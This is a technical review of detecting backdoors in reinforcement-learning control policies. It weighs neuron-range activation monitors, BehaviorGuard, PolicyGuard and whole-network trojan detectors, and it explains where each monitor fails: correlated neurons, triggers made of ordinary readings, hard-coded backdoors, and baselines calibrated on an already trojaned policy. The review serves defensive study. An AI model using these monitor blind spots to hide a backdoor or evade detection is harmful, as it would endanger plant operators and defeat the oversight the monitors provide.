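The defender runs the suspect policy in a trusted environment and records its activations. For neuron j, let lⱼ be the value that 2 per cent of its clean activations fall below, and uⱼ the value that 2 per cent exceed. For a new state s, the monitor computes

c(s) = the number of neurons with hⱼ(s) < lⱼ or hⱼ(s) > uⱼ

and raises an alarm if c(s) is above a set limit.

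In the test, a policy had to cross a grid to a goal square without stepping into lava. It could see seven squares ahead and three to each side. Each episode had a wall of lava with one gap and a separate row of three lava squares, both placed at random. The trigger was a cross formed by the row and the wall, which made the policy walk into the lava. Without the trigger, the policy succeeded in about 95 per cent of episodes.

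Vyas and colleagues recorded the neurons' ranges over 10,000 clean episodes. They tried nine pairs of lower and upper cut-offs, each with 80 different limits on the count. The best pair, 2 and 98 per cent, caught 92 per cent of triggered episodes and raised false alarms in 3 per cent of clean ones, for an F1 score of 0.94. Picking the best setting required triggered episodes, which a defender would not have. The choice may not matter much, though, since most of the nine pairs had an AUROC above 0.95.

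The paper gives the best AUROC as 0.96 in the introduction but 0.98 in the results section. It also describes the layer as having 256 neurons in most places but 64 in the description of the monitor. The correct number is probably 256, because the limits ran up to 80 and a count across only 64 neurons could not get that high. It is also unclear how the monitor combines the steps of an episode into one verdict. All the results come from one trojaned network and one trigger.

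### What the count can and cannot pick up

A monitor that counts out-of-range neurons can detect a trigger that shifts many neurons slightly. Suppose a controller has 64 penultimate neurons that vary independently and follow normal distributions, and a trigger moves each of them by one clean standard deviation. Each neuron then leaves its range in 15 per cent of triggered states, compared with 4 per cent of clean ones, so the average number out of range rises from 2.6 to 9.4. An alarm set at seven or more would flag about 85 per cent of triggered states and only 1.4 per cent of clean ones. The total shift is 8 standard deviations long, which is what k-means needs when 1 per cent of the samples are triggered. If only 0.1 per cent were triggered, k-means would need a shift of 25 standard deviations, while the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates would stay the same.

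However, the neurons of a small controller are not independent. The stirred-tank reactor's policy has three inputs, so its 64 neurons largely rise and fall together. If all of them followed a single reading, the most extreme 4 per cent of clean states would push every neuron out of range at once. No limit on the number of out-of-range neurons could then bring the false-alarm rate below 4 per cent without switching the alarm off.

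The monitor also checks each neuron separately, so it misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. If two neurons always have opposite signs in clean operation, a trigger that makes both moderately positive stays within both ranges. Subspace projection on the activations would catch this trigger, because the clean data lies along a line and the triggered state does not. Projection would miss a trigger that pushes activations far beyond their normal values along a direction in the safe subspace, but the range monitor would catch it.

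Neither has much signal to detect if the clean policy often takes the attacker's action and the trigger has no other effect on the layer's activations.

### A backdoor or an unfamiliar scene?

Vyas and colleagues based their monitor on a comparison of neuron activations in two kinds of state. They recorded 3,219 samples with the trigger visible and 3,682 with the goal visible, then tested each neuron for a difference between the two groups. Many differed significantly. But the trigger is a cross of lava and the goal is a green square, so any network that can tell them apart, trojaned or not, will respond to them differently.

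Statistical significance is also easy to reach with this many samples. The test used, Mann-Whitney, checks whether values in one group tend to exceed those in the other. With independent samples, a neuron would pass at the 5 per cent level if a random trigger sample had a 51.4 per cent chance of exceeding a random goal sample. Such a neuron would be almost useless for detection. The samples are not independent, because each episode contributed three or four on average, so the test overstates the evidence.

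The monitor's 92 per cent detection rate is stronger evidence that the activations differ, but it has the same problem of interpretation. The monitor's 10,000 clean episodes contained no cross, so the cross was new to it. The trojaned policy also heads for the lava after seeing the cross, and some of the unusual activations could come from positions along the way that clean runs may seldom reach. If so, the alarm might come too late to help, and a score for whole episodes does not show when the alarm came.

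The experiment lacks a control in which an untrojaned policy is shown the same trigger and monitored by a detector calibrated on that policy's own clean episodes. If the detector also flagged about 92 per cent of these episodes, the backdoor would not be the cause of the alarms, whereas a rate of about 3 per cent would make the backdoor the likely cause. Vyas and colleagues trained an untrojaned policy for the same task but do not report its activations when the trigger was present.

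Ashcraft and colleagues did run this control on the policies' behaviour. The table shows how often they did what the attacker wanted when the trigger was present.

| Environment | Attacker's goal | Untrojaned policies | Trojaned policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with randomly placed lava | step into the cross | 23–25% | 93% |
| Corridor with coloured walls | choose the wrong object | 2–5% | 100% |
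| Robot car | drive to the hazard | 3–4% | 98% |

The cross is very similar to the trigger that Vyas and colleagues used. The untrojaned policies reached the goal in all the clean episodes, but did what the attacker wanted in about a quarter of the episodes that contained the cross. This suggests that the cross disturbs a policy even without a backdoor, which would make the novelty objection more serious. However, part of that quarter may come from scoring, because Ashcraft and colleagues count reaching the goal as the correct result if a policy never sees the cross.

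The coloured corridor would be a better place to test an activation monitor. Its nine-square trigger is one of about 10 million colour patterns, all equally likely in clean operation. Nearly every clean episode therefore contains a pattern new to the policy, and the trigger is no more novel than the rest. A monitor that flagged the trigger but not other new patterns would have to be detecting the network's response to the trigger.

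Ashcraft and colleagues also made near misses for this task by changing the colours of a few squares in the trigger. They needed these for training because the trojaned policies often misbehaved when a pattern only resembled the trigger. The same near misses could show whether a monitor raises an alarm because the backdoor is active or because of the wall's general appearance.

An operator may not care whether the alarm responds to a trojan or just to novelty if it sounds in time, because handing over control in an unfamiliar situation is sensible either way. The distinction matters more to someone deciding whether to discard the policy, because a novelty alarm is not evidence of a trojan. It also affects the choice of monitor. If novelty explains the result, a monitor on the sensor readings might work equally well without access to the hidden layers.

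### Three per cent false alarms in a running plant

In a plant that runs continuously, a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent per episode would produce a false alarm about every 14 hours, or some 630 a year, if each 25-minute run of the reactor counts as one episode. If the monitor checked every time step separately at the same rate, it would average one false alarm every 14 minutes. These alarms would tend to come in bursts, because successive states resemble each other.

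The F1 score of 0.94 also depends on how common triggers are. The published detection and false-alarm rates are consistent with that score if the test contained about as many triggered episodes as clean ones. If only one episode in 1,000 contained a trigger, about 3 per cent of the alarms would be genuine, and the F1 score would fall to about 0.06. Operators would probably stop responding to alarms that were so often false.

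To cut false alarms to one a month, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 0.06 per cent of runs. This stricter limit would miss more triggers and be harder to calibrate. At that rate, ten thousand clean runs would contain about six false alarms, enough for only a rough estimate, and would take 174 days to record on the real plant. A simulator would be quicker, but its normal ranges might differ from the plant's.

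### Dormant backdoors and clean baselines

When no trigger is present, a trojaned policy's activations may not reveal the backdoor. Ma and colleagues made t-SNE plots of activations from benign policies and from trojaned policies whose backdoors were inactive, and judged the two "indistinguishable". They compared the plots by eye, so they could have missed a small difference. The states the policies visited were also nearly identical over 10,000 time steps.

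The plots contain no triggered states, so they aren't evidence against a monitor that is meant to detect the trigger when it appears. They suggest, however, that the monitor's calibration data would look normal even if the policy had a backdoor.

*BehaviorGuard* makes an apparently opposite claim, that backdoors shift a policy's action probabilities even without a trigger. For each time step it computes

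D = ½ Σ ((pₖ − μₖ)/σₖ)²

where pₖ is the probability the policy gives to action k, and μₖ and σₖ are that probability's mean and standard deviation in clean runs. If an action usually has a probability of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the policy suddenly gives it 0.9, that action alone adds 24.5. The method combines the average of D over a run with the share of steps that have rare values of D, and compares the result with clean runs.

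The two findings can both hold, because they concern different quantities and *BehaviorGuard* applies a numerical test. In practice, though, someone who downloads a trojaned policy and calibrates the monitor on it will build any permanent shift into the baseline, so the shift will look normal. Detecting it requires a clean policy for comparison. The direction of the shift also varies between games. Backdoors spread the values of D more widely in Breakout but concentrated them in a sumo-wrestling game.

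After five suspicious steps in a row, *BehaviorGuard* half the time replaces the policy's action with the most common action at the same time step in clean runs. In games, this restored most or all of the lost performance. It would be riskier in a plant, where the right cooling-water temperature depends on the state of the tank and not on the time since the run began.

*BehaviorGuard* discusses the monitor from Vyas and colleagues but does not test it. The paper's comparisons cover retraining, subspace projection and several methods that search for a trigger. Some of these also have trouble with newer attacks. When a 2025 attack kept its changes to the reward small, the average share of lost performance that two leading defences recovered fell from 88 to 64 per cent for BIRD and from 107 to 72 per cent for SHINE. (A figure above 100 means that the repaired policy did better than the clean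 one.)

### Monitoring states and actions together

*PolicyGuard* does not test a clean-activation monitor either. The closest method in its comparison is an adapted version of Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger and then flags states that produce similar neuron activations. This method fails if the reconstruction fails, whereas a range monitor does not need to reconstruct the trigger.

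*PolicyGuard* trains on 20,000 clean episodes and uses only states and actions. A recurrent network summarises each history, and a Gaussian process learns to predict the final reward from these summaries. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The less a history resembles the clean data, the higher this uncertainty. Because the model needs a complete episode, *PolicyGuard* joins the history observed so far to the later parts of recorded clean episodes and averages the uncertainty over many combinations.

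The table gives average AUROCs for learned backdoors, which are part of the policy network, and for hard-coded backdoors, in which a separate harmful policy takes over when the trigger appears.

| Method | Atari, learned | Two-player games, learned | Atari, hard-coded | Two-player games, hard-coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse with neuron matching | 0.714 | – | 0.500 (variant without network access) | – |
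| STRIP, which needs action probabilities | 0.900 | – | 0.482 | – |
| SHINE, which needs whole episodes | 0.819 | 0.796 | 0.826 | 0.810 |
| *PolicyGuard* | 0.856 | 0.859 | 0.868 | 0.878 |

The hard-coded backdoor is a serious problem for any activation monitor because the harmful rule sits outside the monitored network, so the network's neurons carry no trace of it. They might still react to an unfamiliar trigger, but a trigger made of ordinary readings could leave every neuron within its normal range. An operator who receives a controller as sealed software cannot rule out such a backdoor.

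*PolicyGuard* is also a novelty detector. Its proof that triggered steps have higher uncertainty assumes that the recurrent network separates them from normal steps, placing them further from the clean reference points. Only experiments can show whether it does.

*PolicyGuard*'s false-alarm rate is too high for a running plant. Against one recent attack, it caught 75 per cent of the triggered steps in Pong and 80 per cent in Breakout, but it also flagged about 10 per cent of clean steps in both. At that rate, the reactor would have about 346 false alarms a day. Its scores are not directly comparable with those of the neuron-range monitor, which judged whole episodes of a different task.

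### Judging the whole network

A defender can also check a policy for a backdoor before deploying it. This check is needed only once, so a 3 per cent false-alarm rate would mean rejecting about one clean controller in 33 rather than interrupting a plant every day.

The largest effort of this kind was TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA. Teams submitted detectors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) helped test them on networks the teams had not seen. According to Vyas and colleagues, the reinforcement-learning challenge provided 300 networks for training and testing.

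Acharya, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for discrepancies in how a policy evaluates its observations when it chooses an action. Vyas and colleagues describe the signal as the sensitivity of the policy's advantage estimates. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. If Aᵢ is the estimated advantage of action i and sⱼ is the j-th entry of the observation, the sensitivities are

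Jᵢⱼ = ∂Aᵢ/∂sⱼ

A large value means a small change in one input strongly changes how good an action appears. A trojaned policy has to respond to the inputs that make up its trigger, so it may be unusually sensitive to them.

Sensitivities are easier for a defender to compare across networks than raw activations, because the fifth sensor reading is the same quantity for every policy trained on the same plant. Neuron 5 in one network need not correspond to neuron 5 in another, since the same function can end up in any neuron during training.

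But a sensitivity means little without other clean networks to compare it with. A clean reactor policy should react strongly to temperature, and how strongly will vary with the training algorithm and the random seed. If the defender flags any network that scores higher than all n clean reference networks, a new clean network has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being flagged. This false-alarm rate is 9 per cent with ten reference networks, and reducing it to 1 per cent takes 99.

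A detector that learns what a trojan looks like must be trained on trojaned networks as well as clean ones, and each network is only one example. In the lava grid, the observation has 147 entries and the policy has three actions, so each state has 441 sensitivities, one for each pair of entry and action. That is more than the 300 networks in the challenge, so a detector has to reduce the sensitivities to a few summary features or risk fitting chance patterns.

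Trojaned reference networks can be expensive to produce. Ashcraft and colleagues counted how many of their networks reached a 95 per cent success rate, with trojaned networks judged on the backdoor task:

| Environment | Clean networks | Trojaned networks |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a wall of lava | 415 of 450 | 242 of 450 |
| Grid with randomly placed lava | 496 of 496 | 99 of 741 |
| Corridor with coloured walls | 90 of 180 | 242 of 360 |
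| Robot car, continuous actions | 240 of 240 | 239 of 240 |

At the rate in the second row, producing 100 usable trojaned networks would take about 750 training runs. Another problem is that the trojaned and clean networks performed differently on the normal task. When Ashcraft and colleagues tested the corridor networks, 86 per cent of the trojaned ones reached the threshold, compared with 50 per cent of the clean ones (third row). They suggest that extra training may have helped the trojaned networks. A detector could therefore appear to recognise trojans when it has only learned to recognise a difference in training. As with the neuron-range monitor, the comparison needs clean networks that match the trojaned ones in everything except the backdoor.

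Training hundreds of networks for a small controller may be feasible, but a defender who can train good clean ones has little reason to use the suspect one. Reference networks are mainly useful if a detector trained on one task also works on another. Acharya and colleagues report that their detector still found trojans in new environments and modified architectures. According to Vyas and colleagues, the detector's successes came in two rounds of the challenge, both of which used lava grids with a small set of possible actions.

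The robot car is the closest of the four environments to an industrial controller, since its readings and actions are both continuous. Ashcraft and colleagues did not run detectors on it. A defender may also be unable to calculate an advantage for a controller like this, because the calculation requires an estimate of future reward. Training produces such estimates, but the finished controller does not need them and a supplier may leave them out. The defender could instead measure how sensitive the action is to each reading. For the reactor this gives three numbers per state, but a steep response that occurs only near the trigger would not show up in clean states.

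*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, gives the most recent overall findings. It identifies two main approaches to detecting trojans in finished models. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a network's weights without running the network. It works best on smaller models for which reference networks are available, which suits controllers. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that activates the backdoor. It takes much more computation but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

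They also found that detectors seldom transferred from one field to another, such as from images to language, without substantial extra work. This makes the transfer result from Acharya and colleagues more notable, although two grid worlds are much more alike than a grid world and a chemical plant.

Reese and colleagues tested trojan detectors outside reinforcement learning, on networks that classified Android apps as safe or malicious. Like most controllers, these networks were small and took numerical inputs. The best existing detector in the test, which classified networks by their gradients, had an AUROC of 0.87 overall and 0.62 against the attack that was hardest to detect.
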